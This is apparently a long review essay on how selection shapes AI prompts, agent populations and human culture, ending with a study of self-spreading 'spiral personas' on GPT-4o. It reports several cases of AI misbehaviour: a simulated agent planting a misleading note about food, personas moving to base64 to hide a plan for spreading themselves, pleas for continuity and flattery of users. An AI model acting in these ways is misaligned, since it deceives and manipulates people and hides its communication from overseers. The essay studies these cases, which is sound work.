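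This seems to conflict with Agrawal and colleagues' finding that the selection rule doubled GEPA's gains. However, ReAPO runs every version on the whole training set and bases its revisions on up to 15 failures at a time, whereas GEPA revises after a small batch. ReAPO's more careful revisions may leave less for selection to correct.

Keeping a population of prompts still helps when a revision goes wrong. On an insurance task, an early revision by ReAPO's agent told the system to give its answer as plain text instead of submitting it through the required tool. The affected answers received no score, and every later version inherited the mistake. ReAPO finished at 80.2 per cent, while GEPA, which could return to other candidates, reached 90.3. Shared prompts are a population in this sense because older versions usually remain available after a bad edit.

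A prompt evolved for one model can also improve another model's performance. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini prompts evolved for Qwen3 8B, its average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts that GEPA had evolved for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Good advice seems to transfer fairly well between models, but some prompts depend on the quirks of one model. When the researchers reversed GEPA's objective, it found an instruction that cut GPT-5 Mini's AIME score from 76 to 10 per cent. The instruction still described the task correctly and only added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, but the model began to end most answers with the placeholder from its formatting instructions instead of a number.

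### A market with no stated objective

In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, the rewriting model received only the parent's prompt, with no score or trace to learn from. In each of 25 rounds, all twenty agents had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong.

One version of the market fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer. An agent that answers correctly with probability p then gains 100 − 500(1 − p) units per round on average, so it needs an accuracy of 80 per cent to break even. The other version charged one unit for each token the agent wrote and ignored errors, so agents broke even at 100 tokens. The first agents used about 309, which would bankrupt a typical one in the fifth round. In the control, two agents chosen at random left in each round. The researchers ran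 each condition ten times:

| | Fine for errors | Charge for tokens | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though that market put no price on accuracy. In all three conditions, agents that wrote more were also more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.8, because the model does long arithmetic better when it writes out the steps. Selection for short answers therefore removed those steps and made the answers less accurate. By the end, the prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

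The control makes this result more convincing because it drifted towards longer and more accurate answers, though not by a statistically significant amount. The charge for tokens therefore had to overcome any such tendency in the rewriting model. Users who prefer quick or cheap answers could have a similar effect without wanting worse ones, at least where they can't easily check the results.

### How few bits the market used

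The market that fined errors replaced about 18.5 agents per run. Each choice of a parent from the top quarter counts as two bits, so the replacements total about 37 bits per run.

This total excludes the removal of bankrupt agents, which adds only about 1.4 bits. The market that charged for tokens replaced about 50 agents per run, so its choices of parents supplied up to 100 bits.

Thirty-seven bits is far too little information to specify the prompts. It would specify about eight characters at the first section's rate for random typing. The phrase "You are a rigorous mathematics assistant", which appeared in one of the final prompts, has 40 characters and would take about 190 bits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the wording, and the market only influenced which of its texts survived.

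But 37 bits is enough to change the agents' accuracy. By the Kullback–Leibler measure, raising an agent's accuracy from 37 to 94 per cent takes about 1.1 bits, or 21 bits for all twenty agents. If the rewriting model would have reached 67 per cent on its own, going from there to 94 per cent takes only about 0.3 bits per agent.

A typical prompt had even less selection behind it than the total. Only about five of the founding lineages survived, so at least fifteen of the final twenty agents were descendants added by the market. With only about 18 replacements, most of these descendants were probably one or two rewrites away from a founder. Each choice of parent counts for two bits, so a prompt's history included perhaps two to four bits of parent choice.

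Real users may select less accurately than this market. It averaged each agent's profit over all the rounds it had played, while people often judge a prompt by one or two answers. The experiment also used a single model, and the researchers adjusted the rewriting instruction and other settings in a pilot. The experiment shows that a small amount of selection can produce a large change, but not how often this happens.

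The agents had no memory and no information about their balances, so they did not learn to make money. If the market began to fine errors, a "silent calculator" would still answer briefly, because its brevity is fixed, much like an individual peppered moth's wing pattern. It would then go bankrupt, and the population would adapt by replacing it.

### Cooperation among agents that know the rules

Other experiments put language-model agents in richer environments, usually with more information. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a game in which one agent in a pair could give away part of its resources each round, and the other received twice that amount. The group does best if everyone gives generously, but an individual can gain by taking without giving. Donors saw how generous their partner had recently been, and how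 generous the partner's own partner had been before that.

After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents wrote their own strategies by modifying the survivors' strategies. The system prompt told all the agents to maximize their resources and that only the best half would survive, so they could plan for selection.

Over ten generations, cooperation rose in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of its resources in those three runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two, where cooperation failed. With GPT-4o, average resources fell slightly in all five runs. Results with Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and several promising runs collapsed.

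Keeping half the agents supplies one bit per generation, or nine bits by the tenth, so the starting model matters a lot here too. The experiment also lacks the control that Pilgrim and colleagues later included. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may simply have drifted in the direction of its own bias as it rewrote the strategies. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they could not rule this out.

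The strategies became more elaborate. A first-generation Claude agent started by giving 40 per cent and then followed the average of recent donations. One from the tenth generation had exact weights for three earlier donations, a penalty for meanness and a bonus for the last 14 per cent of the rounds. That bonus could never take effect, because the agents didn't know how many rounds there would be. It was probably passed on because it came with useful rules. The first-generation strategy already responded to a partner's behaviour, so this flexibility was present before selection began.

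### Users who copy each other's assistants

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger simulation, which selected between goals that the researchers had supplied. Three models wrote strategies for games in which private and common interests conflict. Half of the requests asked for a selfish attitude and half for a collective one, and each model then turned its strategies into code. The simulated population had 512 users, each with one combination of model and attitude.

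After every few games, each user looked at a random other user. If their payoffs were πᵢ and πⱼ, on a scale from 0 to 1, user i copied user j's combination with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(πⱼ − πᵢ))).

This selection is weak. Users copy an equally successful peer half the time, and the largest possible difference in payoff raises that probability only to 73 per cent. But the process ran for 2,000 generations, with rare random changes of model or attitude.

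When users played in groups of 64, the collective attitude fell to between 9 and 19 per cent of the population, depending on the game. Total payoffs fell to between 4 and 23 per cent of the range from the worst possible outcome to the best. Groups of four did much better. In a game about sharing a renewable resource, 56 per cent of users kept the collective attitude and payoffs reached 91 per cent of the range. Some small groups consisted only of cooperative agents by chance, and their success gave others a reason to copy them.

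Selection had only six combinations of model and attitude to choose from, and singling out one of six takes just 2.6 bits. It could not improve a strategy, because users drew their strategies from a fixed stock. It did change which goal most of the assistants served, and the group did poorly as a result, though nobody wanted that. The users decided whom to copy by payoff alone, had no loyalty to a product, and could switch freely. Willis and colleagues therefore present the outcome as the direction in which such pressure pushes, and they do not predict how fast real users would get there.

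### A world without a score

*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closest to selection without any objective. It placed twenty agents on a grid with scarce food. They could move, talk, share or steal energy, reproduce, and leave written notes that others could read and edit. An agent died when its energy ran out or after 100 steps. Offspring inherited a slightly altered version of their parent's personality traits, such as openness or dominance. All the agents used the same model with fixed weights, and the researchers ran each condition five times, for up to 3,000 steps.

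In the standard condition, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average, or about 17 full lifespans. Agents divided up tasks, shared food and built on each other's notes. The longest chains had around 175 successive notes, according to the Claude models that analysed the records. In some late notes, agents ordered everyone to report to a "command hub", and in others they called for independence from such orders. Aggression and deception were rare. In one case, an agent left a note that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to mislead the others and have a clear path.

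Several comparisons suggest that much of this behaviour came from the model, although it looks like the product of a long history. When the researchers removed the inherited personalities, the notes' average complexity score stayed at 0.68. When agents could create notes but not read existing ones, chains stayed short and agents divided tasks less. The growth of the notes therefore depended far more on agents reading and rewriting them than on which personalities survived.

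The agents didn't need to evolve a wish to survive. When the instructions gave only the physical rules of the world and no motivation, populations still lasted 1,590 steps on average. The founders began with limited energy, so they must have looked for food from the start. A different instruction could easily override this tendency. Agents encouraged to be creative wrote many notes, neglected to eat and reproduce, and died out after about 108 steps on average, before selection could correct this behavior.

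### New abilities and goals in fixed models

None of these populations showed an ability or a kind of goal-directed behaviour clearly beyond the base model's. Prompt evolution could hardly build a new ability in the sense used here, because anything a model with fixed weights does under an evolved prompt is something it could already do under some instruction. Nobody tested whether the original models could already behave as the simulated societies did.

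However, a prompt can supply knowledge that the model lacks. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write code for a new type of AMD processor, with up to ten attempts to correct each program. On average, the programs used 4.3 per cent of the processor's capacity. GEPA then added relevant passages from the technical manuals to the feedback on failed programs, and used that feedback to evolve a single prompt. With that prompt, the average rose to 26.9 per cent, even though the model could no longer look anything up. The model might never have written such good code from plain instructions, but the new knowledge came from the manuals, and selection only helped to decide which parts to keep.

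It is harder to judge whether the evolved prompts gave the agents goals. Pilgrim and colleagues did not tell their rewriting model that accuracy was rewarded, yet one of the surviving prompts stated that "Accuracy always takes precedence over speed". A capable model could pursue that priority by, for example, writing out the steps or checking the result. However, the priority was not entirely new, because the starting prompt already described an arithmetic service. Arithmetic problems alone also can't show how flexibly an agent would pursue it. A better test would give the agents a calculator that is sometimes wrong and compare how often agents from the market that fined errors and agents from the control notice the mistakes and work around them.

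## Human culture and selection by crowds

Craftspeople often make tools that work well without being able to explain why. Hadza bow-makers in Tanzania, for example, understand some of the mechanical trade-offs in their bows but not others. One explanation is cultural evolution. People copy each other's techniques, then keep and pass on changes that seem to help, so a design can improve over generations even if nobody fully understands it. People who share AI outputs could improve them in the same way. But people also reason about what they copy, which may account for some of the improvement.

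### A wheel that became faster

In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested this explanation with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track and had a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Weights near the hub made the wheel spin more easily, and a slightly unbalanced wheel could start faster. Seventy French students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and all but the first in each chain saw the previous student's last two settings and the resulting speeds.

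The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour among the first students to 145.7 among the fifth, out of a maximum of about 154. The students then answered ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster. The first students scored 4.60 on average and the fifth 4.47, so their understanding had not improved along with the wheels.

Another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory, and their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both balance and distance from the hub. Those who inherited a theory about one factor mostly built wheels that fitted it, and they understood that factor better and the other one worse. An explanation that people pass on with a prompt could narrow the experiments that others try in the same way.

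François Osiurak argues in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that a flaw in the test may have hidden what the students learned. Every question also offered the answer "no difference", which was never correct. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between the other two answers would have scored 5 out of 10 on average, more than the students did. Osiurak's team in Lyon built a copy of the wheel and used longer tests without that option, and understanding rose along with speed. The team reports in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022) that a physical system improved even when people received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors. This fits the team's view that people reconstruct good solutions by reasoning rather than simply copying them.

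The students in the first experiment were not guessing blindly either. Olivier Morin, quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, points out that they avoided settings that reduced both acceleration and speed. Derex and his colleagues accept that reasoning plays some part.

The problem was also small. Each of the four weights had 12 positions, so the wheel had 20,736 possible settings, and identifying the best one takes only about 14 bits of information. A chain made 25 attempts, and the best of 25 random settings would on average beat 96 per cent of all settings. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024) reports a third version, from Gothenburg, and concludes that the participants were ruling out poor weight placements more than improving an artefact. The wheel experiments are therefore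 weak evidence that selection can build something complicated.

### Choosing whom to learn from

A larger experiment comes closer to testing that. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, gave 3,450 people a sorting problem. Each participant saw six images with a hidden order and compared them two at a time. If a pair was in the wrong order, the images swapped places. Participants earned more for using fewer comparisons.

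The researchers set up 20 populations, each with 12 generations of 15 people. The first generation worked alone. In half of the populations, later participants saw the scores of eight people from the previous generation and chose up to three to learn from. In the other half, they could not see the scores. The two halves started from the same first generations, so any later difference came from the scores or from chance.

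Two methods accounted for 80 per cent of those the researchers could identify. Selection sort compares all 15 possible pairs in a fixed order, which always succeeds and is easy to teach. In gnome sort, the participant compares neighbouring images and uses each result to choose the next pair. It sometimes needs only five comparisons, but it is harder to explain and remember. Gnome sort became the main method in eight of the ten populations that could see scores, and selection sort in nine of the ten that couldn't. In the last four generations, the average score was 0.51 with visible scores and 0.43 without them, compared with 0.33 for people working alone.

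Good methods were easy to lose because only 35 per cent of the people who learned from a high performer became high performers themselves. Each high performer therefore needed about three learners to produce one successor, and visible scores attracted those learners. The same balance between copying errors and selection sets the error threshold in genomes.

Thirteen per cent of the people working alone found gnome sort, so the discovery did not depend on selection. Selection preserved this rare discovery and made it common. More practice did not have the same effect in a follow-up, where people who worked alone for 52 trials, as many as four generations had in total, still did worse than the populations with visible scores.

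Both experiments gave people accurate scores, which users who share prompts usually lack. Pasting a prompt avoids the losses that made gnome sort fragile, because the next user doesn't have to understand the text. But when Thompson and colleagues hid the scores, the method that was easiest to pass on prevailed, and prompts may likewise become popular because they are easy to share, even if they don't work well.

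### Music chosen by listeners

DarwinTunes, an online experiment that Robert MacCallum and colleagues published in 2012, used public taste instead of an objective score to select music. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* describes the procedure. A program kept a population of 100 short loops of sound, each produced by a piece of code. Listeners rated the loops on a scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". The program then combined the code of the top-rated loops, added random changes and replaced the parents with the results. Over about 2,500 generations, 6,931 people took part. They judged the loops as they heard them, without a finished piece in mind.

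The first loops were more or less noise, and the later ones sounded like electronic dance music. The researchers had listeners rate loops from different generations side by side. Appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. Loops with clear chords and complex rhythms tended to get higher ratings. Both features stopped increasing at about the same time, below the levels the researchers estimated listeners would like best.

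The main cause was probably poor copying. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, separates this from selection. Let z be a trait such as the clarity of a loop's chords, and w the number of offspring that the loop leaves. The average of z then changes in each generation by

Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of offspring and Δz is the average difference between a loop's offspring and the loop itself. The first term is selection, which is positive if loops with clearer chords leave more offspring. The second is the change that happens during copying, which is negative if the offspring tend to have less clear chords. Progress stops when the two terms cancel, even if listeners are choosing as carefully as before.

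The resulting ceiling can be very low. Suppose each round of selection adds one unit of quality and copying preserves half of the total. Quality then never exceeds two units. If copying preserves 99 per cent, the ceiling is 100 units.

According to the BEACON Center's summary of his comment on the experiment, the biologist Chris Adami thinks that combining two parents probably broke up sets of features that worked well together. For example, a particular chord and rhythm may only sound good together.

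Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, object that DarwinTunes exaggerates the role of selection because real composers do not change their music at random. They cite experiments in which people learned an artificial language from the previous learner's output. The languages acquired basic properties of real ones without anyone selecting among them, because learners changed them in similar ways. Nettle (2020) makes the same point in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* with songs that become simpler over generations. Selection could favour simple songs, but singers could also simplify every song a little as they learn it, a change that belongs in the second term of the Price equation.

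The objection applies even more strongly to AI outputs. In Pilgrim and colleagues' control, accuracy rose without selection, which suggests that the second term can be positive when a language model rewrites a prompt. DarwinTunes therefore probably underestimates how much shared texts could improve and overestimates how much of that improvement would come from people's choices.

### Images that nobody set out to find

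Picbreeder was a website where people bred images. A small network calculated the brightness of each point in an image from its position and its distance from the centre. The site showed 15 random variations of an image, the user picked one or more, and these became the parents of the next 15. Users could publish the results, and anyone could continue breeding from them.

In Picbreeder's first three years, users made over 155,000 selections and published more than 7,500 images, including recognizable faces, animals and landscapes (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011). A session lasted about 20 generations on average, but users mostly built on each other's work, so the average image had 151 generations behind it. The site kept every published image. Most of the top-rated images did not descend directly from other top-rated ones, so if the site had kept only the favourites, it would have lost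 many of the ancestors of later favourites.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, deliberately tried to breed six such images again. They used the same kind of network and the same mutations, but a program selected the images that most resembled the target image. Each run had 150 images per generation and lasted up to 30,000 generations.

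| Target | Generations when first found | Successful directed runs, out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The Skull's ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and users kept these images because they liked them. The 20 directed runs tested 90 million images but failed because they selected for resemblance to the final image, which the useful intermediate steps lacked. Users saw only about 1,100 images on the way to the Skull. Choosing one image in 15 supplies at most 3.9 bits, so the Skull's 74 generations supplied at most 289 bits. In Avida, simpler functions had to be rewarded before EQU could evolve, and in Picbreeder an intermediate image was kept if one user found it interesting.

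The comparison is less favourable to undirected choice than it looks. Woolley and Stanley picked the Skull as a target after users had already found it, and nobody knew beforehand that a skull would appear. Users who wanted a particular image, such as a butterfly, usually failed to produce it too. Undirected choice was good at finding recognizable images, which are far more numerous than images of skulls. Directed search can also succeed with a better method. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work showed gradient descent can reproduce Picbreeder images well if the network's structure is given in advance.

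Selection among AI outputs could therefore reach results that nobody would have thought to aim for. But Picbreeder gives no reason to expect any particular result, such as a system that plans well, unless users happen to like the steps that lead to it.

### Models in place of the users

Earle and colleagues also reran Picbreeder, replacing its users with vision-language models, which can read images as well as text. The main model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose images to continue from, selected parents for 20 generations, published a result with a title and rated other images. Its instructions explained the site but set no goal. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated each condition six times.

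They measured how well the published images covered a list of 1,824 everyday objects, how different the images looked, and how different their captions were. Higher numbers are better:

| Who made the choices | Coverage of objects | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the original site | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Model with standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
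| Model, with a quarter of its selections made at random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model with 1,000 different personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Model with no memory of the previous step | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Random choices throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

With standard settings, the model produced more recognizable images than random choice did but hardly more variety. It kept choosing the same forms, so its collections often contained dozens of near-copies of one, such as a fox. Making some of its selections random increased variety but made the images less sharp. A longer memory did not reliably help. When the model was given its last ten steps, several runs filled up with almost photographic soda cans.

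Instructing the model to adopt different personalities helped most, but only when there were many of them. With ten personalities, each tended to keep to its own part of the collection. One, looking for the colour of terracotta clay, published many nearly identical red squares. A thousand personalities matched or slightly exceeded the human score for variety of captions, but 10 to 20 per cent of their images were noisy patterns that didn't resemble anything. This noise seems to have raised the caption score, so people probably still did better. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

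The replay suggests that much of Picbreeder's productivity came from the variety of human tastes, although there is only one human collection to compare with and 2,000 sessions is a short run. A crowd of AI agents built on one model may share a single taste, and would then drop many intermediate steps that some person might have kept.

### The size of the population

More people should mean more chances of a lucky improvement. Joseph Henrich turned this idea into a model in 2004 to explain why Tasmania appeared to lose complex tools after rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia. In the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread of β, and a few turn out better than the original. In a population of N people, average skill changes in each generation by

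β(ln N + 0.577) − α.

Skill therefore grows only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). The threshold is about 620 people if a typical copy falls short by seven times the spread, and about 4,550 if it falls short by nine times the spread. A technique that is a little harder to copy needs a much larger population, and a population below the threshold gradually loses it.

The result depends on how lucky the luckiest copies are. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* recounts an objection that the model assumes an unusual distribution of skill and learners who almost always find the best teacher. When a population grows from 100 to 1,000, the expected skill of its best member rises by 1.8 standard deviations under the model's distribution, but only by 0.7 under a normal distribution. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*,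 found that population size matters much less if the model uses a different definition of complexity.

Critics also dispute the history. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites an archaeological review which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but kept making more complex things, including canoes and clothes. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had more tools and more complex tools.

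*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* also reports an experiment with paper planes that suggests why extra people may not help. The planes improved over the generations when participants saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four, even though those participants had access to better designs. The extra planes may have overloaded their memory. Participants in the sorting experiment coped with eight candidates, but they had a score for each. A site with a million prompts may likewise be of little use to someone who can't tell which are good.

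### The time it takes

The laboratory experiments needed only a few rounds because a single person could find good solutions. DarwinTunes improved for about 600 generations. If people changed a text and passed it on once a day, 600 generations would take about 20 months. At once a week, they would take more than 11 years.

Major inventions have taken far longer. *12,000-year-old spindle whorls and the innovation of wheeled rotational technologies* describes perforated pebbles that people probably used as weights for spinning thread. Spindle weights became common only thousands of years later, and potter's wheels and carts came after that. The pebbles already had the basic form of a wheel on an axle, so the lack of that idea alone can't explain the delay. Copying was slow and populations were small, but people may also have had little use for a cart before they had roads and animals to pull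 it. Faster copying of AI outputs would shorten delays caused by slow copying and small populations, but not necessarily delays caused by an invention having little use yet.

### Firms as optimizers

Culture has produced knowledge that no single person has. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) criticize the "myth of the heroic brain", the assumption that innovation comes mainly from the power of individual minds. But a body of knowledge doesn't pursue anything, so a firm is a better candidate for an optimizer that is more than the people in it. A firm is an optimizer by the behavioural test. If a supplier fails, the firm finds another, and if the manager who arranged this leaves, it hires a replacement. It can go on seeking profit for a century while its entire staff changes several times.

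Most of a firm's flexibility comes from people who were already capable. Its contracts, targets and procedures direct their competence, much as a prompt directs a language model. Natural selection and upbringing produced that competence, and it is unclear how much selection among firms has added.

In the 2007 essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky argued that selection among firms has added almost nothing to their design. Firms compete and sometimes fail, but new firms don't closely resemble the ones they came from. Much of a firm's character depends on its leaders, who can't be copied when it founds a subsidiary. If a firm has little in common with its ancestors four generations back, only about four generations of selection can add up. By Yudkowsky's calculation, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000,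 and DNA is copied accurately enough for the gene to last that long. Yudkowsky compared weak firms failing to short-lived stars burning out. The long-lived stars remain, but new stars don't inherit whatever made them last.

The economist Armen Alchian made the case for selection in 1950, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. In one of his examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon all the travellers still moving are on that road, and they look as if they had planned well. Firms that happen to make a profit survive in the same way, whether or not their owners understand why. This example alone describes what Godfrey-Smith calls culling. But Alchian added that firms imitate successful rivals, often inaccurately, and that some of the inaccurate copies are improvements.

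Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed this into a theory of inheritance in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. On their account, firms inherit routines, the regular ways in which they make products, hire people and decide what to invest in. A profitable firm grows, so its routines spread even if it never founds another firm. When it opens a second factory, it can use the first as a template. An unprofitable firm looks for new routines, often by copying a competitor. Firms pass on improvements they make during their lifetimes, which doesn't happen with genes.

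This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. A restaurant chain that opens a thousand branches from the same manual copies its routines quite accurately, and it can copy them many times within one chief executive's career. However, people wrote the manual and decide what to change in it, so the variation is guided. Failure alone supplies little information. If half of all new firms close within five years, failure supplies one bit every five years, or 20 bits in a century, enough to specify about four characters of randomly typed text. Growth and imitation select among many routines at once and could add more, but most of the manual still came from someone's reasoning.

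Selection among firms can change goals with far less information. Where competition is strong, owners who accept lower profits to benefit their workers or suppliers may lose ground to owners who don't. The surviving firms could then pursue profit more single-mindedly than most of the people in them would choose. Willis and colleagues' simulated users produced a similar result when they copied whichever assistant earned more. Unlike those simulated users, real owners and governments can see this happening and change the rules.

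## AI personas and agents that spread among users

In April 2025, many people began to report on Reddit that their ChatGPT had "awakened". Their posts were very similar, with claims of self-awareness, talk of spirals and recursion, and rows of alchemical symbols. Adele Lopez described the characters behind these posts in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025) and called them "spiral personas". This is the best-documented case of AI text spreading among ordinary users without anyone steering the overall process.

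### What Lopez observed

Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next three months and a sudden increase at the start of April. Nearly all of them seemed to begin with GPT-4o, which was then one of the main models in ChatGPT. A user typically introduced the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto that the model had written. The account then posted less and less about the user's earlier interests, and the model wrote more and more of the posts. By June and July, some users were pasting messages back and forth so that their personas could talk to each other.

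Users also shared two kinds of text that could bring a persona back. A seed is a short prompt that calls up a spiral persona in a fresh conversation. A spore is a longer description of one particular persona, which lets a user restore it in a new chat or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, and about half the attempts worked. In a 2026 update, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, Lopez lists Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude among the models to which users moved the behaviour.

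### How far to trust the sample

Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, but reported no total number of cases, no fixed search rule and no comparison group. The search covered public posts, so it missed people who kept their persona to themselves. It therefore probably overstates how often personas lead people to spread them.

In the first article, Lopez calls it "a very consistent development" for a persona to start a project, such as a manifesto, a website or a set of seeds, but in the update he puts this at about 30 per cent of cases. Lopez found few complete conversations. In those, the user had often started with a seed, although he describes most cases in the update as spontaneous. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines related cases using users' own logs, from which researchers can tell whether the user or the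 model introduced an idea. Lopez's sample is good evidence that the phenomenon existed and of roughly when it took off, but not of how common any part of it was.

### Three explanations

Lopez considers both a persona that deliberately promotes itself and a pattern that happens to perpetuate itself, and thinks the latter more likely. Several readers suggested that the model simply had a tendency to talk this way. The three explanations predict different things:

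| | A persona pursues its own spread | Selection favours texts that spread | The model has a tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who never saw a seed | Some develop a persona, which then recruits others | Few develop one | Many develop one |
| The developer withdraws the model | The persona finds other routes | Texts that work on other models take over | New cases mostly stop |
| Later seeds | Better, perhaps after sudden redesigns | Gradually better | No better |
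| Symbols and themes | Change when they attract unwanted attention | Drift unless they help the text spread | Appear everywhere at once and change with the model |

The timing is better explained by a tendency of the model than by copying between users. GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, but the burst came within about a week of an update on 27 March 2025. That left time for only a few rounds of copying, unless people passed seeds on within hours. Two other possible causes, a memory feature and an unusually flattering version of the model, were officially released on 10 and 25 April, after the burst had begun.

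The themes also seem to have arisen separately in most cases. Some users were upset to find that strangers had "stolen" the insights they had reached with their own AI. CivAI's article reports that GPT-4o produces spiral themes without a seed and with little encouragement. Other models have similar tendencies. One commenter collected passages on the same themes from models released in 2023 and earlier, and Anthropic found that copies of Claude Opus 4 often drifted into mysticism when they talked to each other. GPT-4o may just have produced this style more readily than other models.

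The case that a persona has its own aims rests on more dramatic incidents. Two personas agreed to continue their conversation in base64, an encoding that people can't read at a glance, and one decoded message set out a posting schedule for spreading the behaviour. When moderators removed such posts from ordinary forums, users founded their own. This looks like reaching the same outcome by another route, which is the behavioural test for an optimizer, but the users may have been acting on their own wishes.

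A commenter on Lopez's first article argued that users who believe they are helping a sentient being in distress are acting out of ordinary altruism when they post on its behalf. On this view, describing them only as hosts would be like describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Selection could still act on the texts if this objection is right, but anyone who proposes selection as an explanation has to identify which features of a text persuade people to pass it on.

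Another commenter compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion passes on almost no information, because the other proteins could already take that shape. If seeds work the same way, there may be no heredity for selection to act on. By Godfrey-Smith's criterion, heredity requires personas from the same seed to resemble each other more than personas from different seeds do. If every seed produced the same spiral persona, the personas would all be alike but inherit nothing from their particular seeds.

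There is a little evidence of heredity. One user reported condensing a persona into a short text and restoring it on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, although models that reason at length before answering tended to drop the character. Only that user judged whether the restored persona was the same as the original.

### What happened when the model was withdrawn

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025 and restored it a few days later, after users campaigned for its return. By March 2026, about half of the accounts that Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about spirals. This decline fits the explanation that the posts came from a tendency of the model, but Lopez doesn't compare it with other online enthusiasms, many of which also fade within seven months. The accounts that kept posting are also hard to interpret, because their users could have gone back to GPT-4o or moved their persona elsewhere.

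Tests of the models gave similar results. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes SpiralBench, in which one model plays a user for 20 turns and another model grades the chatbot's replies. GPT-5 flattered the user much less than GPT-4o did, escalated much less, and disagreed more often. The grader was also GPT-5, so it may have favoured its own style, but users on social media reported the same difference.

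In February 2026, some users who feared losing GPT-4o again were building their own versions of it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). A reader of a later essay on spiral personas thought that new cases had stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone. This is one person's impression, but it is what we would expect if the personas came from a tendency of that model. If selection had already produced texts that spread well on any model, losing one model should have mattered less.

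### Predictions from parasitology

The essay *Persona Parasitology* (February 2026) makes the most careful case for selection. It argues that a pattern of text is being copied and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could therefore be sincere and kind while the text behind it spreads in ways that harm its users. Personas that seem to suffer might spread better, because people want to help them.

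Parasites that need a long relationship with their host tend to do it less harm than those that can spread without it. The essay expects the same of AI text. A persona that depends on months of private conversation should leave its user able to function, whereas one that spreads through public posts needs the user only until the posts are up. It makes four predictions:

- Distinct strains will appear within about a year, each suited to a particular way of spreading or kind of user.
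- Features that help the text spread, such as pleas for continuity, will persist, while spirals and alchemical symbols will drift or disappear.
- If developers suppress the personas, subtler ones will appear within months.
- Very mild and very harmful cases will both become more common, with fewer in between.

According to the essay, if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. It is now late 2026, but nobody appears to have published the comparison. A negative result would also be hard to interpret if the number of cases had stayed small. GPT-4o was first withdrawn 128 days after the start of April 2025, which is enough time for about 18 rounds of copying at one a week.

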